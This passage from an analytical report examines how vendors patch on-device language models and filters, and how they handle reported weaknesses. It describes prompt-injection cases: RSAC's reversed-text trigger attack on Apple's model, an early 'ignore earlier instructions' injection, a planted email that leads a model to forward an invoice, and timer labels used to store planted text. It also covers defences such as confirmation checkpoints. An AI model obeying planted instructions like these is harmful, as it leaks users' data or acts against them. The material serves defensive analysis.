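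A cloud model's operator can also watch for repeated attempts and limit or close the attacker's account. If it stores requests, it can search them for other uses of a successful attack prompt. Google and Microsoft can't do this for their local models, because AICore keeps no record of requests and Windows doesn't send prompts to Microsoft. When a researcher reports a weakness in one of these models, the vendor can't search past requests to see whether anyone has already used it.

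Closing accounts doesn't help much against indirect injection. The request containing the planted text comes from the victim's account, so a ban would punish the wrong person. However, the operator might notice the same strange passage arriving from many accounts, or catch the attacker testing the attack.

With Private Cloud Compute, Apple can replace the model on its servers for everyone at once, as with other cloud models. But as with a local model, Apple can't search past requests for attacks, because it has promised not to store what users send. A vendor's ability to monitor attacks therefore depends on its privacy design as well as on where the model runs.

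Local systems can still produce some warning signs without revealing anyone's text. In its transparency note for Phi Silica, Microsoft advises developers to track how often moderation blocks something, while complying with privacy law, and to let users report harmful answers. Chung and Badhe propose a minimal event record for organizations that manage many devices, with events grouped by feature, policy and software release. An administrator could use it to spot a jump in blocked requests after an update. But the count of blocks leaves out attacks that the filter misses, so the most serious attacks would be the hardest to find this way.

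### Apple's system releases and separate files

Apple ties its on-device model to the operating system. According to Apple's change log for developers, the model changes when a person updates to version 26.4 or 27. The log lists improved guardrails alongside the new model for 26.4. Someone who stays on version 26.3 keeps the old model.

However, the safety components are separate files. The Eclectic Light Company found that two of the 23 disk images for AI features in macOS 15.5 have names that identify them as safety guardrails, one for language and one for generated code. The Mac checks a cryptographic seal on each image before loading it, to make sure nobody has altered the file. The number had grown to 28 by macOS 26.2, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026). The images arrive with macOS updates, but the article notes that Apple could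 also install or update them separately.

iDrop News' *Apple Resolves Issues with AI Models in iPhone 17 Lineup* explains that Apple doesn't preinstall its language models on new iPhones. The phone downloads them from Apple's servers when the user turns on Apple Intelligence. Some owners of the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air lost the feature after a few days and couldn't download the models again. Apple apparently fixed the problem on its servers, without an iOS update, according to heise online's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence problem with iPhone 17*.

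A Mac also keeps a catalogue of these files. boberito (2025) found it in the system's diagnostic reports and described it in *IQ Check*, a post for administrators of Apple devices. The catalogue can mark a file as downloading, stalled or out of space, and can warn when the version in use is not the latest available. An error message posted on the Apple Developer Forums identifies the override files, Apple's fixed lists of phrases, as a separate downloadable set.

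In the forum thread *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a developer reported getting a guardrail error after asking the model to extract the time from "Go to gym at 7PM". The Mac was missing a safety file, which Apple's staff called a bug. The filter had failed closed, meaning it blocked text it couldn't check. This is annoying for developers but good for security, since a device with an incomplete download doesn't run the model unfiltered.

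The only evidence of the missing file's purpose is its name, which contains the words "safety", "embedding" and "deny". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so the file may hold examples of forbidden text for the filter to compare with new text. If so, Apple could block paraphrases of a newly discovered attack by adding an example, without retraining a classifier.

These reports show that Apple can deliver safety files separately, but not that it has ever sent a changed filter to devices between system releases. Such a change may be why the developer's published app began to trigger the filter around the release of version 26.5, but the new system version could also explain it.

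Apple has another channel for urgent repairs, called Background Security Improvements. Help Net Security's *Apple starts issuing lightweight security updates between software releases* describes small patches for Safari, its WebKit engine and other system libraries, available since version 26.1. Users who switch off or remove these must wait for a later release. Apple's *Background Security Improvements support* adds that only the latest system versions get the patches. In August 2026, Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* listed a single release, a WebKit patch from March. Apple may never have used this channel for a language model or its filters.

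### Background updates on Android and in Chrome

Google can update Gemini Nano without releasing a new version of Android. The Play Store distributes the Android service AICore, and updates to AICore keep the model current, according to jetstream.blog's Japanese article *オンデバイスAI「Android AICore(Gemini Nano)」とは?*. A fix should therefore reach phones whose manufacturers are slow to release Android updates, provided the phones support the model and run Android 14 or later.

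The phone downloads a new model in the background. It keeps the old one for up to three days so that it can switch back immediately if the update "encounters an error", according to Google's *About Android AICore*. This protects users from a broken download, but a phone that switches back also loses any security fix that came with the new model. Three days may also be too short to discover subtler problems, such as a model that refuses medical questions, because developers often learn of these from their users.

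Google has to repeat some of the work for each of the three model generations in use. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) lists two preview builds of the newest generation, both labelled for the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Phones with other chips presumably need their own builds. Google's documentation doesn't specify whether AICore's safety filters arrive with the model or separately.

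Chrome's update process is better documented. The browser checks for a new model when it starts, and checks daily for new task-specific LoRA weights. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome downloads each new model in full, because the weights can differ too much between versions for a partial update to save time. Chrome keeps using the old model until the new one is ready, then switches without restarting. Someone who leaves Chrome open for two weeks may therefore get new LoRA weights within a day but not get a new model until the next restart.

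Chrome's filters seem to be separate files too. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* examines a Mac's file-system log from April 2026. Four smaller models appeared alongside the main one, and the post identifies them as text-safety and prompt-routing models. The main model's folder name began with 2025.8.8, which looks like a date. If it is one, the April download installed a model more than eight months old.

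### Windows builds for each processor

Microsoft updates Phi Silica through Windows Update, separately from the rest of Windows but often at about the same time. Microsoft's 2025 release list shows new versions on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June. The May version had three entries, which Warp2Search matches to Intel, AMD and Qualcomm processors. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* reports that the list had 62 entries for Phi Silica by August 2026. At three entries per version, that would be about 20 versions in 16 months.

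The builds don't always match. In June 2025, two of the three entries had version 1.2506.707.0 and the third had 1.2506.709.0. In May 2026, Microsoft's notices for Intel and Qualcomm computers both listed version 1.2605.856.0. The notice for AMD computers, which has a notice number only two higher than Qualcomm's, lists 1.2604.515.0. The second part of a version number appears to be a year and month, so AMD owners may have received a build from April, or the notice may contain a mistake.

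Separate builds make testing slower. Kaya found that two 4-bit copies of one model can refuse different prompts, so a vendor that tests a fix only on its Intel build can't be sure that its other builds behave the same way.

The notices give little detail about what changed. The one for Intel calls the update "a new release", and the one for Qualcomm mentions "improvements". Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026) reports that new models arrived every few weeks without visible changes, and that most entries led to general Windows release notes. If Microsoft fixed a weakness this way, outsiders would have to compare the old and new versions to find out.

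Windows installs these model updates automatically, but only on computers that already have the latest cumulative update for Windows 11. Someone who postpones Windows updates therefore also postpones fixes to the model. Support for the Home and Pro editions of version 24H2 ends on 13 October 2026, and computers that stay on it will probably stop getting both Windows updates and model updates.

### Old versions in use

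The vendors' release records show when an update became available but not how many devices have installed it, so the public can't tell from these records how many people still use a vulnerable model or filter. General adoption figures for iOS or Android would be only a rough guide, because most of the phones they count may be too old to run the model, and the model can change without a new system version.

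Suppose that 30% of the devices still without a fix install it each week. After four weeks, 0.7⁴, or about 24%, would still lack it. That would be about 34 million of the 140 million devices that had Gemini Nano by April 2026. If 10% of all devices never install updates and the rest install them at the same weekly rate, the share without the fix after four weeks is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24, or about 32%, and it never falls below 10%. The 30% and 10% are invented, but fixes for every local system reach devices gradually, whereas a cloud operator can replace the old version for everyone.

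Apple expects old versions to remain in use, and its *Updating prompts for new model versions* shows developers how to keep one prompt for versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4 and later. iPhones running the earlier versions lack the protections against RSAC's attack that Apple added in 26.4.

Some old devices don't need fixes for Apple's language model because they can't run it. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s iOS 26.4, iPadOS 26.4, and macOS 26.4 updates* (2026) reports that two such devices, the iPhone XS and XR, can't run iOS 26 and received iOS 18.7.7 instead. Macs that stayed on macOS 15 have Apple's own AI features, though not the framework that lets outside apps call the model. These Macs still get security updates, but it is unclear whether those updates include newer guardrails.

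### Four kinds of repair

A vendor or developer can respond to a reported attack by adding a filter rule, retraining the filter, retraining the model, or changing the code around the model. These fixes differ most in how much must be sent to the device and how much of the weakness they remove. The speeds below are rough estimates because vendors don't publish how long each step takes.

| Repair | What the device needs | Likely speed | Side effects | What still gets through |
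|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filter rule | A small file | Hours or days, if the vendor sends it separately | Blocks harmless text with the same phrase or character | Rewordings and other encodings |
| Retrained filter | A model of perhaps 150 MB | Weeks | New false positives on any subject | Attacks adapted to the new filter |
| Retrained model | Several gigabytes, with a build for each type of chip | Weeks or months | Different answers and refusals in every app | Injections, though perhaps less often |
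| Change in app code | An app update or a new setting from the developer's server | Hours to weeks for each app | Extra steps or lost features | Attacks on other apps, and actions the user approves by mistake |

A good defense against RSAC's reversed text is a rule that deletes the right-to-left override character from the model's input and output. Few people would notice, because Hebrew and Arabic letters already carry their own direction and rarely need this character. But the trigger could still make the model obey the planted instruction, so the attacker could use another encoding or ask for something inoffensive.

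Retraining the filter on reversed text would also help against variants that don't use the override, though it could make the filter less accurate on ordinary text. Apple's filters have about 300 million parameters, which would take up 150 MB at four bits each. At 50 megabits per second, that would download in 24 seconds, and the 4.95 GB file for Apple's largest on-device model in about 13 minutes. Building and testing an update probably take much longer than downloading it.

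The trigger depends on the model's weights, so only retraining can weaken its effect on the model itself, but the new model may have its own weaknesses. Apple describes the model in 26.4 as better at following instructions and calling tools. That should help it follow the developer's instructions, but it could also make it carry out a planted request more reliably.

For the invoice request, the most reliable fix is a change in app code, such as a confirmation step or a rule that stops the model from using the sending tool while it reads a stranger's message. But each developer, not the vendor, has to make this change in each app, so an abandoned app will never get it.

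### Why a new model breaks working apps

Developers usually write a prompt by trial and error. If the model adds an unwanted introduction, for example, they add a sentence forbidding it. The finished prompt is fitted to one model's behavior. When the vendor retrains that model to correct a single fault, its other behavior changes too, because nearly every answer depends on the same weights.

An update can raise a model's average score and still break prompts that used to work. Suppose the old model handles 80 of an app's 100 test prompts correctly, and the new one handles 85. The new model may have fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 new ones. Researchers call these 10 negative flips. tianpan.co's *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Apple's researchers found negative flip rates of up to 60% for some combinations of tasks and models. That figure is second-hand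 and covers the worst cases, so it doesn't predict the rate for an ordinary update. The rise in refusals that developers reported after 26.4 is the same kind of problem.

LoRA adapters depend even more closely on one model. If *W* is a table of weights in the original model, an adapter adds a correction *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

For a *W* with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 4 million numbers, *B* and *A* might hold 64,000 numbers in total. Training fits those numbers to one particular *W*. If the vendor replaces *W* with a table of a different shape, the adapter can't load. If the new table has the same shape, the adapter may load but give worse answers without raising an error.

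Apple's system checks that an adapter matches its model, so a mismatched adapter doesn't fail silently. One developer reported on the Apple Developer Forums that the fourth beta of macOS 26 rejected an adapter as incompatible with the system's model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* told developers to train a separate adapter, of about 160 MB, for each version of its toolkit and to test each one for safety. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, a troubleshooting guide, lists a drop in accuracy after a system update as a known problem and recommends retraining the adapter.

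Apple's staff have since said in *Adapter Training Toolkit* that they were "no longer supporting adapters", replying to a developer who asked for a toolkit for version 27. Developers lost a way to specialize the model, but Apple can now replace it without issuing a new toolkit and waiting for apps to be updated.

Google tests each new model itself for its ready-made functions, such as summarizing and proofreading. According to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025), it tests in every supported language, using language models, statistical measures and human raters, and then trains a new adapter for any function that needs one. An app that calls the summarizing function should therefore keep working when the model changes, but a developer who writes custom prompts still has to test them.

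Apple recommends comparing the two models during the beta period, because the older one isn't available afterwards. It also suggests that developers keep prompts on their own server, so they can change or restore one without releasing a new version of the app. They can then correct an unsafe prompt within hours, but anyone who breaks into that server can change the instructions in every copy of the app.

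Letting apps pin an old model would avoid many of these failures, but it would also leave a known weakness in every app that kept the old model. Apple refuses to offer pinning, so its fixes reach more apps.

### Whether local models are harder to patch

Changing a local model requires sending a large new file to every device, and may disrupt apps that use the model. Filters may be easier to update. Apple's safety files are separate from its main model, and Chrome's seem to be too, so either company could probably send a new filter without replacing the model. A connected device might then have the new rule within a day, though Apple's one documented repair of this kind came with a system release.

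Remote switches narrow the gap further. Microsoft tells developers who use Phi Silica to include a kill switch, a setting that lets them turn the feature off quickly if they find a safety problem. A mail app with such a switch could stop summarizing messages on every connected computer almost as fast as a cloud service could. The developer has to build the switch in advance, and it works only for that app. None of the three vendors' documents cited here describes a switch that turns off the shared model for all apps.

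A phone that fetches email every few minutes but doesn't install updates, perhaps because its storage is full or its owner has turned them off, is at greater risk than an offline device. Both miss the fix, but only the connected phone keeps receiving new email from strangers. Attackers can also compare the old and new files on their own device to find the weakness the vendor fixed, then use it against people who haven't updated.

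Jailbreaks are even harder to fix on a local model, because the user attempting the jailbreak owns the device and can decline the update. A cloud operator can retire the vulnerable version for everyone.

People can still study an old model after the vendor replaces it. Apple's adapter toolkit for version 26 included files that let registered developers run the system's base model on a Linux machine and train adapters for it. Anyone who kept those files probably has white-box access to a version of Apple's model, contrary to what RSAC's researchers believed. Apple changed the model in 26.4, and the copy may not match the model on every phone running version 26. Where it does match, an attacker can search for a new trigger offline, and the phone's owner can fix the problem only by installing a newer system.

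## How vendors have responded to reported weaknesses

Before repairing a reported weakness, a vendor has to decide whether it is a security flaw. This is usually easy for ordinary software, but much harder when a language model follows instructions in a stranger's email. The public record of these decisions is short, and most of it concerns Apple.

An early case dates from the first beta of macOS 15.1, in 2024. According to The Decoder, a user named Zhou wrote text that closed the user's part of the prompt early, then added what looked like a new system instruction to ignore the earlier ones. Apple Intelligence followed that instruction, and Zhou published his code on GitHub. The Decoder gave Apple some credit because many chat systems were easier to trick.

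### RSAC's report and Apple's fix

RSAC reported its attack through Apple's security research portal on 15 October 2025. Apple released iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which contain protections against it, 160 days later, on 24 March 2026. RSAC published its technical post in April, after Apple's team had reviewed it. RSAC had seen no sign of attackers using the method. It advised users to upgrade, since it thought they could do little else except avoid apps that combined Apple's model with sensitive data.

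Many security researchers give vendors 90 days before they publish, so 160 days is long. Version 26.4 also brought a new on-device model, so Apple may have waited for a scheduled release. The new model makes the fix hard to judge, because RSAC's trigger might have stopped working on it anyway. RSAC describes the change as hardening against its attack, but AppleInsider noted in April that Apple hadn't publicly explained what it did.

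It is unclear how far Apple's fix extended. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* reports that Apple also changed Private Cloud Compute. RSAC's own posts, which are closer to the source, mention only iOS and macOS.

Nobody outside RSAC and Apple appears to have published a retest. Running the old attack on version 26.4 would show only whether Apple had stopped that attack. A better test would combine a new trigger, found using the new model, with a different way of disguising text.

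With each software release, Apple lists the security flaws it fixed, normally crediting the finder and giving a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. As of June 2026, *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) had no entry for the Foundation Models framework and no credit for RSAC or its researchers. The same was true of *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) as of July. The iOS notes do include a Siri flaw with a CVE number, but it involves an attacker with physical access to a locked phone.

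Apple left RSAC's attack off both lists. It could still add the attack, since it sometimes adds entries late and added several to both lists on 11 May. The omission suggests that Apple didn't class the attack as a vulnerability in the usual sense, though Apple may have had another reason for it. Companies often use CVE numbers to find devices that lack an important fix. Because of the omission, they couldn't use this method to identify an iPhone running version 26.3 as exposed to RSAC's attack.

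### A flaw with a definite repair

Apple fixed a flaw in Private Cloud Compute in server release 5E290.3, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official catalogue record. The flaw came from faulty handling of file paths and might have let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Apple paid $150,000 to Drinor, the researcher at the security firm who found the flaw.

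The flaw was in darwin-init, the first program to run when one of Apple's servers starts. It downloads software archives and unpacks them into a temporary folder. For some archive formats, it joined the folder's path to each file name in the archive without checking the result. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a file named ../c unpacked into /a/b ends up at /a/c, outside the intended folder. Security engineers call this path traversal.

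Two other safeguards didn't stop the attack. A function meant to validate the archive's configuration was empty in the source code that Apple published. A checksum, a short code that reveals whether an archive has changed, was an optional part of the configuration, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. Drinor used the flaw to write files with full administrator rights during startup and to send the server's telemetry, including records about inference, to a machine he controlled.

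CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium. Its assessment lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, the protection of data against unauthorized changes. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with Drinor's claim that he could write files as administrator. Either the score is too low or his account makes the flaw sound broader than it was.

The fix for a path traversal flaw is easy to specify. Before writing a file, the program works out the full path and stops if it leads outside the intended folder. This check covers every possible file name because ordinary code can determine exactly whether a path is inside a folder. There is no comparable check for which sentences in an email a model should ignore, so a fix for RSAC's attack may not stop an attack worded differently.

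Outsiders can also check the server repair more easily. Before a phone sends a request, it verifies that the server is running software listed in a public log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download each release, start it in a virtual machine on their own Mac, and modify or debug it. Drinor used these tools to find the flaw, whereas RSAC had to infer how Apple arranged its on-device filters.

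The conventional flaw didn't necessarily become public faster. Apple reserved its CVE number on 11 November 2025, and the record appeared 188 days later, on 18 May 2026. Companies can reserve numbers in advance, so the reservation date may not be when Apple learned of the flaw.

### What the vendors' rules reward

In a bug bounty program, a company pays researchers who report flaws privately. The program's rules show what the company considers a flaw, since a report outside them earns nothing and may get less attention.

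Apple's largest awards are for attacks with a clear technical result. It offers $1,000,000 for a remote attack on requests to Private Cloud Compute that lets the attacker run their own code there with any privileges they choose. It pays much less for bypassing the Mac permission system that controls which apps can read photos and other private data. A researcher who obtains protected data earns $1,000, or $5,000 to $10,000 if they also capture a Target Flag. Apple introduced these flags in November 2025 as objective proof that an attack works, and it pays for them once it has verified the report, even if it has no fix yet.

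Prompt injection does not fit neatly into Apple's guidelines, which require a report to name the security or privacy mechanism that the attack bypasses. Suppose a user has given a mail app permission to read their messages and send mail, and text planted by an attacker causes the model to forward an invoice through the app. The attack bypasses no permission check, because the app was allowed to read the invoice and send it. A researcher could argue that the attack bypassed the model's guardrails, but Apple may consider those a safety matter rather than a security one, since its 2026 talk on securing apps treats the two separately.

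Apple's guidelines also require a working exploit or reliable proof of concept, numbered steps and an explanation of the impact, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. A prompt injection that works three times in four can meet this standard if the reviewer tries it several times. But if Apple replaces the model before the reviewer tries it, the injection may fail and a valid report may look false.

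In 2026, Apple also limited how many reports one researcher can have open, citing the growing volume of AI-generated submissions. It can pause a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated unvalidated AI submissions, and more than two pauses can lead to removal from the program. The limit can also block genuine findings. According to 9to5Mac's summary of a Financial Times report, a seven-person company called Bynario couldn't submit more after reporting five bugs in 2026. Apple began reviewing its findings after the newspaper asked about them. Some limit makes sense for language models, because a program that searches for triggers can produce thousands of different strings that exploit the same weakness.

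Google and Microsoft have written rules specifically for reported AI weaknesses. Google's separate AI bounty program, opened in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report offensive answers through the product's feedback button. It offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for what Google called rogue actions, in which planted text makes an assistant do something harmful with the victim's account or data. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems, as of 2025, rated an injection by its effect on people other than the attacker. An injection that stole another user's data without any action by that user could be rated critical. Either company may have changed its rules since.

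Under both sets of rules, getting a model to take an action counts for much more than getting it to produce forbidden text. RSAC's published test made the model display insults, so it would probably have earned little. The attack on the user's contacts that RSAC's research chief described to The Register would have had a stronger case for a reward.

Microsoft assigned a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, to a 2025 prompt injection attack on its cloud assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which an email could make the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

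There appears to be no public case in which a researcher reported a prompt injection or jailbreak in Gemini Nano or Phi Silica and the vendor announced a fix. This is weak evidence of how secure the two models are, because fewer researchers may have attacked them, or the vendors may have fixed problems without announcing it.

### Reporting duties under European law

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities if attackers are actively exploiting them. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The requirement covers products already on the market, including phones and laptops.

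The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text seems to fit that definition, whether or not the vendor assigns it a CVE number. But the duty to report it begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness in a system without its owner's permission.

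RSAC's attack wouldn't have met that condition, because RSAC knew of no victims. A jailbreak by the phone's owner wouldn't meet it either, since the owner consents to the attack. The invoice attack would meet it if someone used it on a real victim and the vendor found out. Vendors have difficulty detecting attacks when prompts stay on the device, so local processing may keep many attacks from becoming reportable. Responsibility for reporting is also unclear. If the shared model followed the planted text but one app sent the email without asking for confirmation, Apple and the app's developer could each hold the other responsible.

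### Apple's advice to developers

Apple's fullest public response to indirect injection is *Secure your app* (2026), a talk given at its developer conference in June. It acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem, which it calls "an active research area". It therefore advises developers to assume that some planted instructions will reach the model and to limit their effects. The talk covers only outside attackers, not offensive output or attempts to get around the guardrails.

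The speakers use the example of Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers. To organize a tea party, the model behind a new feature reads the user's calendar, chooses guests and orders the tea. Apple distinguishes two ways planted text can interfere. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action, for example so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the model takes, so that a request to summarize an email ends with the app opening a malicious web page and passing the email to it.

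The defence begins with threat modelling, in which the developer lists what an attacker could control and what they could gain. For Loose Leaf, the developer would first list everything that goes into the prompt. The calendar is untrusted because anyone can send the user an invitation. The friends' feed is also untrusted, since a friend can post anything. The developer then lists the actions that the model can take and the damage each could do:

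| Action | Possible damage |
|---|---|
| Order tea | The user loses money |
| Post to the public feed | The post reveals private information |
| Delete a photo | The user loses the photo, especially if the app has no undo |
| Set a brewing timer | The timer's label stores planted text for a later attack |

The list needs some thought because even a timer could be used in an attack. The model chooses the timer's label, so planted text could make it write an instruction there. When the user later asks to see their timers, the label enters a new conversation, even though the attacker's original post may have disappeared by then.

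Apple recommends starting with deterministic mitigations, which are fixed rules in ordinary code that don't depend on the model's judgement. It argues that developers can audit and reason about these rules more easily. In an app that uses the Foundation Models framework, the main deterministic mitigation is a checkpoint called onToolCall. When the model calls a tool, the framework runs the developer's checking code before the tool. If that code reports an error, the tool never runs. The code can prompt the user to confirm the call, or block it without prompting.

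A second checkpoint, historyTransform, runs before the model reads the conversation. The developer can use it to remove sensitive details, such as an address in an old order, so that the model never receives them and can't leak them. The change lasts for only one step of the model's work, so the code must reapply it at each step unless the developer stores it with a separate feature.

The same checkpoint can also apply spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text. Apple describes this as a probabilistic defence because an attacker can write text that cancels the markers' effect. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on a form of spotlighting support this caution. Markers are easy to add, but they aren't reliable enough to protect anything valuable.

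Apps can also offer actions to Siri, and Apple's system handles more of the security for these. When an app adopts one of Apple's standard descriptions of an action, such as deleting photos, the action inherits a risk rating. Before Siri runs the action, the system uses the rating and the current situation to decide whether to ask the user, so setting a timer might need confirmation in one context but not in another. Apple doesn't explain in the talk which circumstances raise the risk, so developers can't predict every confirmation.

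Siri also works on a locked phone, which could help a thief, so each standard action has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the phone first. A developer can make the rule stricter, but an app that weakens it won't build.

### An injection that succeeds without sending anything

The request to forward an invoice shows how a checkpoint works. Suppose the mail app uses Apple's framework and gives the model one tool to search the user's mail and another to send messages. The user opens an email from a stranger and asks the model what the sender wants.

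1. The app gives the model the user's question and the email, which contains the planted request. The input filter finds nothing offensive and lets the text through.
2. The model mistakes the planted request for its task and asks to search for last month's invoice. The developer's checking code allows this because a search doesn't send anything.
3. The model asks to send the invoice to the stranger's new address.
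4. The checking code recognizes the sending tool and pauses. It shows the user the full address and the name of the attachment, both taken from the model's tool request.
5. The user had only asked a question, so they tap Cancel. The code reports an error, and the framework doesn't run the sending tool.

The attacker has fooled the model in steps 2 and 3, but a better trigger wouldn't have changed the outcome because the checking code runs regardless of the attacker's wording. The details in step 4 should come from the tool request because a compromised model might describe the message falsely, for example as a routine receipt.

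The app should probably end the conversation after the user cancels. Apple explains that when the check fails, control returns immediately to the model's loop with the planted email still in the conversation, so the model may try again. It might also write a message urging the user to approve the next request.

Disabling the sending tool whenever the conversation contains a stranger's message would remove the risk of the user making the wrong decision. But the app could no longer answer a stranger's email automatically, which may be the feature its developer most wanted to sell.

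### Where confirmations fall short

The guarantee covers when the check runs, but not whether the person makes the right decision. If a planted instruction fools the model 76% of the time, as RSAC's did, and a hypothetical 5% of users approve the resulting request without reading it, the attack succeeds 3.8% of the time. The share who approve without reading would probably rise with the number of confirmations. Someone who approves 20 legitimate actions a day does so 7,300 times a year, and the dialog for a single attack would look much like the others.

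Siri asks for confirmation mainly before risky actions, which helps by keeping the number of confirmations down. But the system then has to judge risk correctly, and an attacker can look for an action that it rates too low, such as the one in Apple's timer example.

Data poisoning is harder for users to notice than an action they never requested. If a user asks the app to message their mother, the prompt "Send to Mom?" looks correct, but an attacker who had already saved their own number under that name would receive the message. Showing the full number would help only users who remember their mother's number. The app could instead ask for confirmation when the model creates or changes a contact, before the false entry can mislead anyone.

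The protection also depends on each developer. In Apple's sample code for the framework, the function that asks the user for confirmation is a placeholder that the developer has to replace. The sample asks for confirmation only when the model orders tea, and not when it uses the posting tool, which Apple's threat model describes as a way to leak private information. Sample code is meant to be simple, but Ibrahim and colleagues found Android apps whose developers had copied insecure example code unchanged.

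It would be safer to reverse the rule, so that the code lists the few tools that may run freely and requires confirmation for all others. A tool added later would then need confirmation by default, whereas Apple's sample would let it run. Splitting the posting tool in two would also help. The sample's version both publishes the user's post and fetches other people's, so a confirmation would interrupt the user even when the model was only reading the feed.

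None of these checkpoints protects against misleading text, such as an email summary that ends with a planted warning to log in at a certain address. The model writes the warning without calling a tool, so onToolCall never runs. The model could also leave out the one sentence in the email that would have made the user suspicious.

A developer can reduce this risk by making addresses in the summary unclickable and by labelling it as generated from a stranger's message, though the user would still have to notice the label.
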